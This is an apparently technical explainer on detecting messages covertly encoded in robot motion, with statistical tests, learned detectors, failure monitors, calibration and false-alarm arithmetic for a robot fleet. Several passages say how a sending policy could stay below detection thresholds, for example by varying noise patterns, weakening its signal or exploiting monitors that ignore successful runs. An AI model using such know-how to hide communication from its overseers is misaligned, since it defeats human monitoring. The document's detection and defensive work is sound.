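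The receiver has a large advantage over the inspector because the key lets them compare the footage with the exact noise pattern, which the robot's ordinary movement does not follow. If this movement behaves like random interference, the message in the example would stand out by about 2 standard deviations in a single window, ten times as much as it does for the inspector. In one Discovery experiment, Chang and colleagues chose a band that overlapped the robot's dominant frequencies and still decoded every message from 12 seconds of video. Those messages used all the added noise, so the result does not show how well fainter ones could be decoded.

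Changes in the scale of the policy noise can make the keyed signal even harder to detect. Amir and colleagues explain that when a policy suddenly becomes more or less cautious, the change in noise scale spreads the signal's energy outside its band. An inspector with the policy's records can correct for this, but the footage does not show the noise scale.

### Comparing axes and repeated runs

A message can also create correlations between parts of a recording that should be independent. In the simulated football task, Chang and colleagues gave all three robots on a team the same noise pattern. Ordinary policy noise would be independent between robots, so a high correlation between their recovered draws would be suspicious. Amir and colleagues generate a separate sequence for each dimension of the action, which avoids this kind of correlation.

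Reusing a pattern over time may make a message even easier to detect. Suppose a message makes up 1 per cent of the noise variance, and the sender uses four ten-second patterns equally often. The inspector divides the recording into ten-second windows, calculates the correlation between every pair and averages the results. In about a quarter of the pairs, both windows contain the same pattern. The table compares this test with the test of a known 20 per cent band, in standard deviations above the message-free average.

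| Length of recording | Power in the band | Average correlation between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 14 |
| 8 hours | 17 | 114 |

As the recording gets longer, the pair test improves faster than the band test because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of windows. Doubling the recording's length doubles the pair test's result in standard deviations, but multiplies the band test's result by only about 1.4. These figures assume that the inspector has the recovered draws and knows where each symbol begins. An inspector who didn't know where the symbols begin would have to try different window lengths and starting points.

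Real recordings contain many innocent correlations. The motion of one joint pushes on the next, and a rough spot in a gear may disturb the arm every time it passes the same angle. The inspector should therefore compare the correlations with those in the baseline. Comparing runs that do different jobs may also help, because friction at a particular angle should not produce the same pattern when the arm takes another route. The sender could avoid repetition by changing the patterns with the time of day, which Chang and colleagues suggest as a way to stop people from replaying old messages.

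### Evidence from human motion

Che and colleagues ran the closest published tests, using recordings of human movement. Their software describes each stretch of about ten seconds partly by 256 numbers for the style of the movement. Normally these are random draws from a bell curve. To embed a signature, the software keeps the size of each number random but uses its plus or minus sign to carry part of the signature. It first scrambles the signs with a keyed sequence, so that they look random to anyone without the key.

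A neural network trained to separate signed from unsigned motion did no better than guessing. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.51, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.54. When the researchers removed the scrambling, the area rose to 0.99. When they instead made the signature easier to read by adding a small correction to signed motion only, the area rose from 0.51 to about 0.78.

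The researchers then tested what an observer could learn by combining up to 256 clips from the same person. One kind of test checked whether any of the 256 numbers tended to be positive or negative across the pooled clips. Another kind compared the signs of numbers that carry copies of the same signature bit. The table gives the highest area under the curve for each kind.

| What stays the same from clip to clip | Pooled test | Sign-pair test |
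|---|---|---|
| Neither the message nor the scrambling | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| The message | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| The scrambling | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the message and the scrambling both stay the same, each number has the same sign in every clip, so its average moves away from zero. One clip isn't enough to reveal this, but detection was perfect when the test pooled more than two. If only the scrambling stays the same, the changing message hides this bias, but the signs of two copies of the same bit still consistently match or consistently differ, which the sign-pair test detects. An inspector who examined each recording separately could therefore miss a message that would be obvious from a few recordings together.

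To use the sign-pair test, an observer must first recover the 256 numbers from the motion and must also know which of them carry copies of the same bit. Che and colleagues allow for an observer who knows the whole system except the key, but an inspector facing an unfamiliar encoding would have to search for numbers that share a bit.

Another test added a keyed noise pattern to finished motion. A detector separated marked from unmarked clips perfectly, even when the pattern changed each time. This mark had about twice the signature's position error and six times its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so a fainter mark might be harder to detect.

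The near-perfect secrecy of the full scheme depends on what motion the observer treats as normal. It was measured against unsigned motion that the software had also given a random style. Signed motion was far jerkier than the original recordings, with a jerk of 153 m/s³ against 39. Most of the difference came from the software's processing, which produced a jerk of 138 even with the signature switched off. A robot policy that always starts from random numbers could hide messages in a similar way. But if a robot used such a process only when sending a message, its use might reveal the message's presence.

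### Other work on video and sensor data

Motion vector steganalysis looks for messages hidden in compressed video, though its name can suggest that it examines physical movement. Motion vectors are numbers in the video file that record where each block of pixels has moved from in an earlier frame. Hiding a message in them changes the file but not the robot's movement. For the tray robot, these methods could help check whether the camera or recording software is the sender.

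Some video steganalysis detectors check motion vectors for local optimality. Video software normally chooses a vector that represents a block efficiently, so a slightly different vector should be worse. If small changes would improve many of the vectors, someone may have altered them. *Generalized Local Optimality for Video Steganalysis in Motion Vector Domain* (2021) describes how senders responded with changes that preserved local optimality, and how detectors then used more accurate measures of efficiency. According to *Motion Vector-Domain Video Steganalysis Exploiting Skipped Macroblocks* (2023), other detectors look for unusual agreement or disagreement between the vectors of neighbouring blocks.

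An inspector could try a similar check on a robot that plans movements by minimising time or energy. If the robot repeatedly chose a path when a slightly different one would have used less, the choice might carry a message. However, many learned policies do not calculate either quantity, and their ordinary choices may be far from optimal.

Al-Sharif, Guyeux and colleagues (2017), in *On the usefulness of information hiding techniques for wireless sensor networks security*, arranged readings from a sensor network as an image and hid data in them with nsF5, an image-steganography program. In their simulation, the station that collected the readings could not detect the change. A robot's joints are mechanically linked, so an inspector could predict their values more accurately than readings from separate sensors.

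### What researchers have left untested on robots

Chang and colleagues do not claim to hide the presence of a signal, and they describe two ways someone without the key could find it. An observer with reference recordings of the robot's normal motion could look for excess power in a frequency band. If the code reuses the same noise patterns, an observer with several recordings of the same symbol could look for a correlation between them. Chang and colleagues did not try either approach, and they left detection by classifiers for future work.

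No later study appears to have filled this gap. Chang, Lin and Echizen, who hid messages by placing objects near a robot arm, also called for a formal test of secrecy.

An inspector with the logged actions and a trusted policy should have little difficulty detecting the noise-based method, since the keyed noise puts nearly all its power in one band. It is much less clear what an inspector could find in video alone. Researchers could test this by applying the band-power test to video of Chang and colleagues' task-performance trials, which included 50 simulated runs of each task carrying a message and 50 carrying meaningless noise. The noise is equally strong in both sets, so the test would show whether the message can be detected from the noise's pattern.

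## Learned detectors

The tests described so far all measure something the inspector chose in advance, such as the power in a frequency band. A learned detector is a program, often a neural network, that learns what to measure from example recordings. It may detect patterns that nobody thought to test for, but this depends heavily on which examples the inspector gives it.

### Models of normal behaviour

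One kind of detector needs only message-free recordings. The inspector trains a model to predict each reading from the ones before it, runs the model on a new recording and flags the windows that it predicts badly. The simplest score is the average squared error. If the model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, the inspector can use the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable recordings. For bell-shaped predictions it is, apart from a constant,

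score = Σ [ (*x*ₖ − *m*ₖ)² / (2*s*ₖ²) + log *s*ₖ ]

where *x* is the reading, *m* is the prediction and *s* is the standard deviation that the model expects. An error of a tenth of a degree then adds more to the score when the arm is at rest than when it is swinging a tray.

This design requires only that the sender's encoding make the recording less probable under the model, which Colored Noise Coherency may not do. Suppose the inspector trains the model on random draws recovered from a clean policy. These draws are independent, so the best prediction is always zero, and a window's score depends only on the sum of its squared draws. The keyed draws have the same average square, so they get the same score on average. They are easier to predict than clean draws, but a model trained only on clean draws has no examples of the pattern to learn from. To get around this, the inspector can train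 the model on summaries of each window, such as its entropy, regularity score and power in each frequency band, instead of on single readings.

### Classifiers trained on planted messages

The inspector can also plant messages in some recordings and train a classifier to separate them from clean ones. For each window, the classifier gives a number *c* between 0 and 1. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds, with enough data and a suitable training method, then

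*c* / (1 − *c*) ≈ *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

The right-hand side is the ratio used in the ideal test, so a *c* of 0.9 means the window is about nine times as probable with a message as without one. The classifier therefore approximates the ideal test without an explicit cover model.

However, *p*₁ here covers only the encodings that the inspector planted, so this design depends on the real sender using one of them or another that leaves the same traces.

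The inspector should plant the messages while the robot is running, because a policy corrects its course after each small nudge. If the inspector adds the nudges to a finished log, those corrections will be missing. The classifier could then learn to detect their absence, which would not help it find a real message.

### Telling two batches apart

A classifier can also test whether two batches of recordings differ at all, with no planted messages. The inspector labels one batch A and the other B, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If neither batch contains anything that the other lacks, its accuracy on windows it has not seen should be close to chance. A permutation test shows how far above chance is too far:

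1. Train the classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.
2. Shuffle the labels A and B among the windows, then repeat the training and measurement.
3. Do this many times, say 999.
4. Count the shuffles that gave an accuracy at least as high as the real labels did. Add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

The result is a p-value, the chance of doing at least this well if the batches do not differ. For example, if the classifier labels 58 per cent of the windows correctly, and 13 of 999 shuffles do as well or better, the p-value is 14/1,000, or 0.014. The real labelling is included in the count because, if the batches do not differ, it is one more shuffle and is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is valid even for a poor classifier, though such a classifier would miss more messages.

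The test assumes almost nothing about the encoding, except that the classifier can learn the difference it makes. It relies heavily on the batches being alike in every other way, because a change such as a newly polished floor can also separate them. Shuffling single windows is wrong if each day has its own conditions, because a classifier might pick out the windows of one suspect day with 95 per cent accuracy and do the same for any other day.

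The inspector can check this by relabelling whole days. With ten baseline days and one suspect day, there are 11 ways to choose which day is labelled suspect, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. To reach 1 per cent, the inspector would need 99 baseline days.

A better option is to create the two batches by experiment, with the inspector choosing at random before each run whether the policy uses its own random draws or draws from a trusted generator. The weather and the state of the gearbox would then not differ systematically between the batches. With ten runs of each kind, there are 184,756 possible labellings, so the p-value can be very small. This experiment could expose a message in the policy noise but not one in the mean action.

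*Real-Time Covert Timing Channel Detection in Networked Virtual Environments* describes a similar comparison for cloud computers. A secure virtual machine mimics the suspect one, and the method uses wavelets, which break a signal down by both time and frequency, to look for differences between the two. It has the advantage of needing no historical traffic. A second robot would be a less exact copy than a second virtual machine, which is a reason to switch the draws on the same robot instead.

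### Evidence from network timing

Researchers have tested classifiers for planted messages most often on network traffic. In *SnapCatch*, Al-Eidi, Darwish and colleagues (2021) turned packet delays into pictures by arranging 256 successive delays row by row in a 16-by-16 grid and colouring each square according to the length of its delay. They measured eight features of each picture, trained four types of classifier on those features using 75 per cent of the data, and tested them on the rest.

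The researchers hid messages of 8, 64 or 128 bits in the traffic between two computers in different countries. Their "greedy" channel used delays of twice the average for ordinary traffic, the "cautious" channel half the average, and the "ultra-cautious" channel a quarter. For each channel, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the best SnapCatch classifier, then that of corrected conditional entropy.

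| Channel | 8 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.8 / 82.0 | 100 / 85.5 | 100 / 89.8 |
| Cautious | 74.3 / 63.0 | 91.4 / 76.8 | 95.8 / 81.7 |
| Ultra-cautious | 61.3 / 58.0 | 74.5 / 63.0 | 76.8 / 66.5 |

SnapCatch did best in every comparison, but its lead was only about 3 percentage points for the shortest and stealthiest messages. The figures may also slightly overstate its performance, because the best type of classifier was different for each channel, and an inspector who did not know the channel would have to choose one in advance.

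Most of SnapCatch's features ignore order, although its picture format suggests that it analyses patterns over time. Shuffling the squares would not change the mean, standard deviation, mode, median, skewness, kurtosis or integrated density, which for pictures of equal size is the mean multiplied by a constant. Only the centre of mass, which shows where the brighter squares lie, depends on order. SnapCatch is therefore largely a shape test, and would probably struggle to detect a robot that replays yesterday's pauses in a new order.

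Al-Eidi and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify whether a message was at the beginning, middle or end of a stretch of traffic. These were right 97.8 per cent of the time for 8-bit messages, probably because of the centre of mass. First-order entropy scored 33.3 per cent, the same as guessing, because it takes no account of order. For a robot inspector, locating a message could narrow the search to a few minutes of footage. But every stretch in this experiment contained a message, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

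Weissenborn and Wendzel (2025) report in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that a later adaptive encoding made SnapCatch less accurate, and that detectors using isolated binary trees have since improved detection of such channels. The name suggests isolation trees, which split a set of recordings at random points until each recording is alone. Unusual recordings tend to need fewer splits, so the method can be used to look for anomalies without any planted messages. It would still depend on messages being unusual, which they were not in the varied traffic that Iglesias Vázquez and colleagues tested.

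*Network-Based Machine Learning Detection of Covert Channel Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) claims detection performance above 99 per cent in industrial networks, even against some evasion tactics. Its detector uses the entropy of packet contents and needs no model of the physical equipment. That makes it easier to install, but it would not work on a robot with no network link because it relies on network traffic.

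### Robot sensors and sound

Published anomaly detectors for robots are designed mainly to detect attacks and faults. *A comprehensive approach, and a case study, for conducting attack detection experiments* (Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues, 2017) compares seven ways of detecting false distance-sensor readings on the Amigobot, a small wheeled robot that drove towards a wall and stopped 0.3 metres away. None of the seven used a neural network, but some built a simple model of normal behaviour from runs recorded in a trusted environment.

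Four of the methods used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each step, the detector updates a running total:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ| − *b*)

Here *ŷ* is the expected distance, *y* is the measured distance, and *b* is slightly larger than the average error in trusted runs. Ordinary errors therefore lower the total towards zero, while a long series of larger errors raises it above the alarm threshold.

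A message that changes the readings only slightly can keep the average error below *b*. Suppose ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, which makes their average size about 2.0 centimetres, and the inspector sets *b* at 2.2. If a tampered sensor adds or subtracts half a centimetre to encode each bit, the average size rises only to about 2.04 centimetres. This is still below *b*, so the total tends to fall however long the message is.

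The Amigobot's start-up was also too variable to test, so the researchers switched detection off for the first 10 centimetres of each run. At the commanded speed, the robot would cover that distance in about a third of a second. An inspector checking for messages should still look at such gaps, because a sender could use them on every run.

Sound provides a check that does not rely on the robot's own logs. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) recorded a small desktop arm with a phone microphone 30 centimetres to 1 metre away. They wanted to check whether the arm was carrying out its commands, even if an attacker had taken over its software. They cut the sound into one-second chunks, measured features such as loudness and the spread of energy across frequencies, and trained four classifiers to recognise movements along different axes and at different speeds. Under baseline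 conditions, all four identified individual movements with over 80 per cent accuracy, and the researchers report similarly high confidence for whole jobs such as packing.

This is far too coarse to distinguish a stop at 41.2 degrees from one at 41.4. Like RIDS, it is also weak when the policy is the sender, because the arm then carries out its commands correctly and sounds as it should. Sound might be more useful for checking times. The features come from overlapping frames of 20 to 40 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 to 20 milliseconds. If motor starts and stops are clearly audible, the inspector could time the robot's pauses to roughly that precision and compare them with the log. Erdogan and colleagues did not set out to detect hidden messages, so this use would need its own trials. If the tray robot's released footage includes sound, the audio is another stream for the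 inspector to test.

### Monitors that predict failure

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. They can fail on unfamiliar tasks, so researchers have built monitors that warn of failure while the robot is working. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that covers many tasks, and several more followed in 2026.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives a general definition of these monitors. The monitor turns everything observed so far into a single number that measures how much the run differs from successful ones. It raises an alarm at *T*, the first time the number exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the time limit for the task, then

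false-positive rate = *P*(*T* ≤ *H* | the task succeeds)

The tray robot can deliver a tray to the right bench while sending a message. The task still succeeds, so by this definition an alarm would be a false positive. Engineers who tune the monitor to reduce false positives may therefore make it less sensitive to messages.

Training has a similar effect. The robot delivers the tray whether it stops at 41.2 or 41.4 degrees, so both runs get the label "success", and the labels don't train the network to preserve the difference. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that first learns a compact representation of what matters for failure, then predicts how the robot's next actions will change that representation. A good representation for predicting failure could treat the two stops as identical.

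Other monitors measure the policy's uncertainty, which is closer to where a noise-based message would be. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares its own detector with two of these. One measures the entropy of the policy's action distribution, and the other, STAC, measures how much the policy's plan for the next few steps differs from its previous plan for those steps. But a sender can replace random draws with keyed ones without changing the distribution the policy appears to draw from, so the score of a monitor that examines only that distribution may stay the same.

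Some monitors read the policy's internal signals. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that these contain signs of coming failure that the actions and images do not show. An inspector might train a similar monitor on planted messages instead of failures. If a policy had learned to send a message through its mean action, its internal signals would have to represent the symbol in some form. The monitor would not help with a tampered motor controller, which acts after the policy has finished computing. Researchers do not appear to have tried this approach, even for messages sent by the policy itself.

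Failure monitors could still catch a sender whose message makes the robot drop trays. But in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, messages harmed task performance no more than the same amount of meaningless noise.

### How accuracy figures mislead

High accuracy often overstates a detector's ability, and one common reason is that the same encoder produced the training and test messages. SnapCatch's results come from classifiers trained on examples of the channel they were tested on. An inspector can estimate performance against an unknown encoding by leaving one encoding out of the training data, testing on it, and repeating this for each encoding. The worst result is a more useful guide than the average, though a new encoding could still be harder to detect than any of those tested.

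Recordings from a single run can end up in both the training and test sets, which is one reason to split the data by robot and by day. Suppose an inspector records ten clean runs and ten runs with planted messages, cuts each into 60 windows and shuffles all 1,200 windows before splitting them. The classifier can learn to recognise each run by its tray weight or lighting and associate these with that run's label. It might then score nearly 100 per cent on the test set but do no better than chance on a new run. To check for this, the inspector can give each run a random label and retrain, repeating this several times. If the average accuracy stays well above 50 per cent, the classifier is recognising runs.

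The method of counting successes matters too. Many tests of anomaly detectors on sensor data use point adjustment, which treats an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. Imagine a useless detector that flags 1 per cent of all readings at random. If a message occupies 500 readings, or five seconds of the joint log, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

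Point adjustment would give this detector a detection rate of over 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A fair comparison would score clean stretches the same way. The detector would then also flag 99.3 per cent of clean five-second stretches, which shows that it is worthless.

Flagging a whole run after any single alarm also raises the false positive rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses this rule for one of the methods it tests, a vision-language model that checks the latest camera frames for signs that the robot is failing. If such a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of moments, and its errors were independent, it would flag 95 per cent of clean 300-moment runs. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share would be lower, but measuring how much lower requires a test on whole runs.

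Test data may also contain anomalies that are too easy to detect. If the planted messages change an angle by 5 degrees, almost any method will find them, and comparing methods shows little. The same is true if every message comes at the end of a recording, because a detector that gives higher anomaly scores over time will do well. The inspector should therefore run a very simple test, such as a threshold on the standard deviation, alongside any neural network. If the simple test scores almost as high, the data are too easy to justify using the network.

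Researchers often test on equal numbers of clean and message-carrying windows. For the ultra-cautious channel with 128-bit messages, SnapCatch's neural network missed about 47 per cent of the messages, but 98.7 per cent of its alarms were correct. If the test set was evenly balanced, the network raised about 7 false alarms per 1,000 clean windows. With the same error rates, only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct if one window in 1,000 carried a message.

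### Turning a score into a false-positive rate

A neural network's score has no fixed meaning. A score of 0.9 may be rare in clean recordings from one robot and common in those from another. Conformal calibration gives the score a meaning by ranking it among the scores of clean windows that the inspector kept out of training. With *n* such windows, the p-value of a new window is

*p* = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

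and the inspector flags the window if *p* is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 clean windows and a target of 1 per cent, the inspector flags a window if its score is higher than the tenth-highest clean score. The argument is the same as for the permutation test. If the new window is clean and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of those places lead to an alarm.

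This works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but the 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of clean windows the inspector might have collected. For a given set of 999 independent windows, the true rate is usually between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. With only 99 windows, a score must exceed all of them to raise an alarm. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but the rate for a given set could easily be as high as 3 per cent, in line with the 3/*n* rule for baseline windows.

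Several of the failure monitors already use conformal methods. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies its threshold during a run because ordinary scores change as the task proceeds. For the tray robot, this would allow higher scores while the arm is lowering a tray than while it is waiting. VLA-FAIL uses constant thresholds for two scores and raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. As with the paired entropy cutoffs, each threshold would need to be stricter to keep the overall false-positive rate on target.

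An inspector can't simply reuse a failure monitor's calibration. FailureSpot calibrates on successful runs, and a run with a hidden message may well have succeeded, so the baseline could include runs that carried messages.

The calculation also stops being valid when conditions drift. In the invented pause scores from earlier, clean windows averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the message added 4. With plenty of clean windows, calibrating at 1 per cent would set the threshold at about 14.65. The next table shows what happens if gearbox wear then moves all the scores up or down.

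| Average clean score | Flagged per 1,000 clean windows | Flagged per 1,000 message-carrying windows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 204 |
| 10 (as calibrated) | 10 | 372 |
| 11 | 34 | 569 |
| 12 | 92 | 750 |

An upward drift soon produces a noticeable number of false alarms, but a downward drift is easier to miss. It reduces the number of alarms, which looks like an improvement even as the test loses nearly half of its ability to detect messages.

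Robot policies face a similar problem when they move to new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents VLA-TuG, a failure monitor with stated limits on its rates of false alarms and missed failures. On new tasks, these limits held in up to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for the other methods tested. Because the limits still failed in at least 14 per cent of runs, the tray robot's inspector should recalibrate when the robot's job changes, as well as when its hardware does.

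Detecting gradual drift requires regular checks with fresh clean recordings, such as short runs with trusted random draws at the start of each shift. A change in the 1 per cent alarm rate would take too long to notice, because 48 independent windows a day should produce only about one alarm every two days. Counting the clean scores above the calibration median is quicker. About 24 of the 48 should exceed it, but if the average score has drifted from 10 to 11, about 33 will. That is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected count, so the drift would show up within a day.

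## How many false alarms are tolerable

A false-positive rate that looks low in an experiment can be unworkable on a fleet of robots. Suppose a company runs 100 of the tray-carrying robots for eight hours a day, and the inspector tests their recordings in ten-second windows. Each robot produces 2,880 windows a day, so the fleet produces 288,000. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean 2,880 false alarms a day, or one every ten seconds of the shift. To get down to one a day, the inspector needs a rate of about 3.5 in a million.

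The network timing tests described earlier fall far short of this. At the 20 per cent limit Faber allowed, this fleet would have 57,600 false alarms a day. Faber concluded that the existing methods were probably not reliable enough for a realistic network.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one window in 10,000 carries a message and the test catches every one. The fleet then produces about 29 true alarms a day. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate it also produces 2,880 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alarms are true. In general,

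share of alarms that are true = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where *b* is the share of windows that carry a message (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The next table applies the formula to the fleet, with *b* at one in 10,000.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms if the test catches every message | True alarms if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
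| 1 in 100 | 2,880 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 50% | 33% |
| 3.5 in a million | 1 | 97% | 94% |

Halving the detection rate makes much less difference than moving down a row. An inspector who has to choose should usually accept a lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test by its accuracy, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of a break-in. Even with perfect detection, the software needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of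 its alarms to be true. If it detects 70 per cent of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, the share falls only to 58 per cent.

Axelsson also considered a site that could tolerate 100 false alarms a day. With at most two real break-ins a day, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be true, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He thought a low share of true alarms would teach the security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in terms of cost, since acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

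The problem also affects searches for hidden messages in images. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* gives the example of an investigator who finds thousands of images on a suspect's computer and has a test with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If five of 5,000 images carried messages, the test would flag about 255 images, and about 250 of those would contain no message.

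All these calculations depend on an assumed base rate. Axelsson called his own figures subjective, and nobody knows the rate for robots. Messages would also come in runs rather than spread evenly. The fleet's 29 message-carrying windows could all come from one robot that transmits for just under five minutes, and on a day when no robot transmits, every alarm is false. It therefore makes more sense to combine the evidence from each robot's windows and judge whether that robot is sending messages than to judge each window separately.

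### Measuring detectors at very low rates

Researchers in image steganalysis often report a detector's average error, which is the mean of its false-positive rate and the share of messages it misses, measured at the threshold where that mean is lowest. Butora and Bas point out in *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis* that this describes only one point on the ROC curve, so it doesn't show how the detector performs at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

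*Towards dependable steganalysis* (Pevný and Ker, 2015) proposed a different measure, FP-50, which is the false-positive rate when the detector catches half of the messages. Pevný and Ker tested it on about 4.06 million clean photographs and 407,000 with messages, from 43,026 Flickr users. Their detectors combined the votes of 300 simple classifiers, each using a random selection of the image's measured features. The usual approach sets each classifier to minimise its average error and then takes a majority vote. Pevný and Ker instead gave all the classifiers the same false-positive rate and varied the number of votes needed for an alarm. They also tried a training method that penalises false positives more heavily. The last column below shows what the same rates would mean for the robot fleet.

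| Detector | Messages missed | False-positive rate | False alarms a day on the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual thresholds | 0.13% | 0.907% | 2,612 |
| Standard training, new thresholds | 45.8% | 0.0326% | 94 |
| New training, new thresholds | 51.2% | 0.0056% | 16 |

Only the third detector raises few enough alarms for a person to check each one, even though its average error is 26 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for the first. The third detector's false-positive rate is about 1 in 18,000, which is still 16 times too high for one false alarm per fleet-day. The messages were also large, and Pevný and Ker considered them easy to detect, so results would be worse for fainter messages.

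A detector's true false-alarm rate can differ from the one the inspector aimed for. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 clean images to set thresholds for seven image-watermark detectors, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On 500 new images, five of the seven had rates between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent. On the fleet, a rate of 3.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent would add nearly 7,000 false alarms a day.

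To check a false-alarm rate of 3.5 in a million by experiment, the inspector needs about 864,000 independent clean windows without an alarm, by the 3/*n* rule. The fleet records that many windows in three days, but if each robot supplies only one independent window every ten minutes, the check takes 180 working days. By then, gear wear or a software update would probably have changed the baseline.

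Calculating a false-alarm rate from theory avoids having to measure it on a very large sample. Levecque, Klein and colleagues note in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that reliably checking a one-in-a-billion rate would take more than ten billion images. They worked with JPEG images saved at the highest quality, where rounding errors follow nearly the same distribution whatever camera took the picture. Their detector runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the 64 pixel positions in a JPEG block. It divides the permitted false-positive rate by 64 for each test because each one is another chance of a false alarm.

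This worked on artificial images but exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on 70,000 real ones, partly because neighbouring pixels in smooth areas are correlated. The researchers then discarded the smooth blocks, refused to classify the 3 per cent of images that had too few blocks left, and replaced the theoretical distribution with samples from about 100 real clean images. With these changes, the detector kept to its permitted rate even below 1 in 10,000. At low rates, it was much less sensitive than an older detector that offers no control over the false-alarm rate.

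Butora and Bas recovered some of the lost sensitivity with a neural network. Its raw scores for clean images follow a bell curve whose variance shrinks predictably as the images get larger, so they could calculate a threshold for any image size. The calculated false-alarm rates closely matched the measured ones down to about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, their 40,000 test images should produce only about four false alarms, so the match there is rough.

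On a robot, the closest equivalent to these rounding errors is the random draws recovered from a trusted copy of the policy, because their distribution is known exactly. An inspector could calculate a threshold for them without 180 days of recordings. But a very strict threshold misses most messages when the test covers one window at a time. The earlier test of power in a known frequency band caught nearly three-quarters of message-carrying windows at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. At 3.5 false positives in a million, its threshold rises from 26 to about 33 per cent of the power, and it catches only about 7 per cent of those windows.

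Some tests avoid statistical false alarms. *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) describes a method that tries to prove that no original image could have produced a given JPEG block. If the proof succeeds, somebody has modified the block. Checking even one block can take a very long time, so the researchers estimated detection rates by assuming unlimited computing power. A simpler version might work for a robot. If the inspector supplies the random draws and has the exact policy, the logged command should match the calculated one to the last digit. A mismatch would suggest that something had changed the command, although a software fault or a different processor's rounding could also cause one.

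### Adding up evidence over time

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test can combine many windows that would each be too weak to raise an alarm. The version tried on the Amigobot added up the sizes of sensor errors. If the inspector knows the distribution of scores with and without a message, a more sensitive version adds up log-likelihood ratios:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + log [*p*₁(*x*ₖ) / *p*₀(*x*ₖ)])

Here *x*ₖ is the score of window *k*, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are its probabilities with and without a message. The test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

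For example, suppose clean scores follow a bell curve and a message raises their average by 0.45 standard deviations. A window that scores two standard deviations above the clean average adds about 0.8 to the total, while a window with an average clean score subtracts 0.1. The total therefore keeps falling back to zero during clean operation, and rises by an average of 0.1 per window once a message starts. Without the floor at zero, four clean hours would take the total down to about −144, and a message would need another four hours to bring it back to zero.

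The average rise during a message is the relative entropy per window, *D*, which here is 0.1 nat. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The average delay before an alarm is therefore roughly *h*/*D* windows. Clean data produces a likelihood ratio of *e*^*h* or more with a probability of at most *e*^−*h*, which makes the average gap between false alarms at least about *e*^*h* windows. Putting the two together,

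delay in windows ≈ log(windows between false alarms) / *D*

If the inspector allows one false alarm per robot-day, the gap between false alarms is 2,880 windows, whose natural logarithm is 7.97. Dividing that by 0.1 nat per window gives a detection delay of about 80 windows, or 13 minutes. A channel running at 0.2 bits a second, the rate achieved on a single real robot, leaks 160 bits in that time.

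One false alarm per robot-day still means 100 a day across the fleet. Reducing this to one per fleet-day raises the gap between false alarms to 288,000 windows but adds less than eight minutes to the delay, which becomes about 126 windows, or 21 minutes. The leak rises to about 250 bits. A test that judged each window separately would be much slower. With the same signal and one false alarm per robot-day, it would flag about one message-carrying window in 620, so the average wait would be 1 hour 43 minutes.

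These figures assume that the windows are independent and that the message is a fixed, known signal that continues until the alarm. An inspector who doesn't know the signal could run a separate CUSUM for each of 100 possible signals. To keep the total to one false alarm per robot-day, each CUSUM would need a gap of 288,000 windows between false alarms, so the delay would again be about 21 minutes. This works only if the real message closely resembles one of the 100. A sender that weakens its signal lowers *D*, which lengthens the delay.

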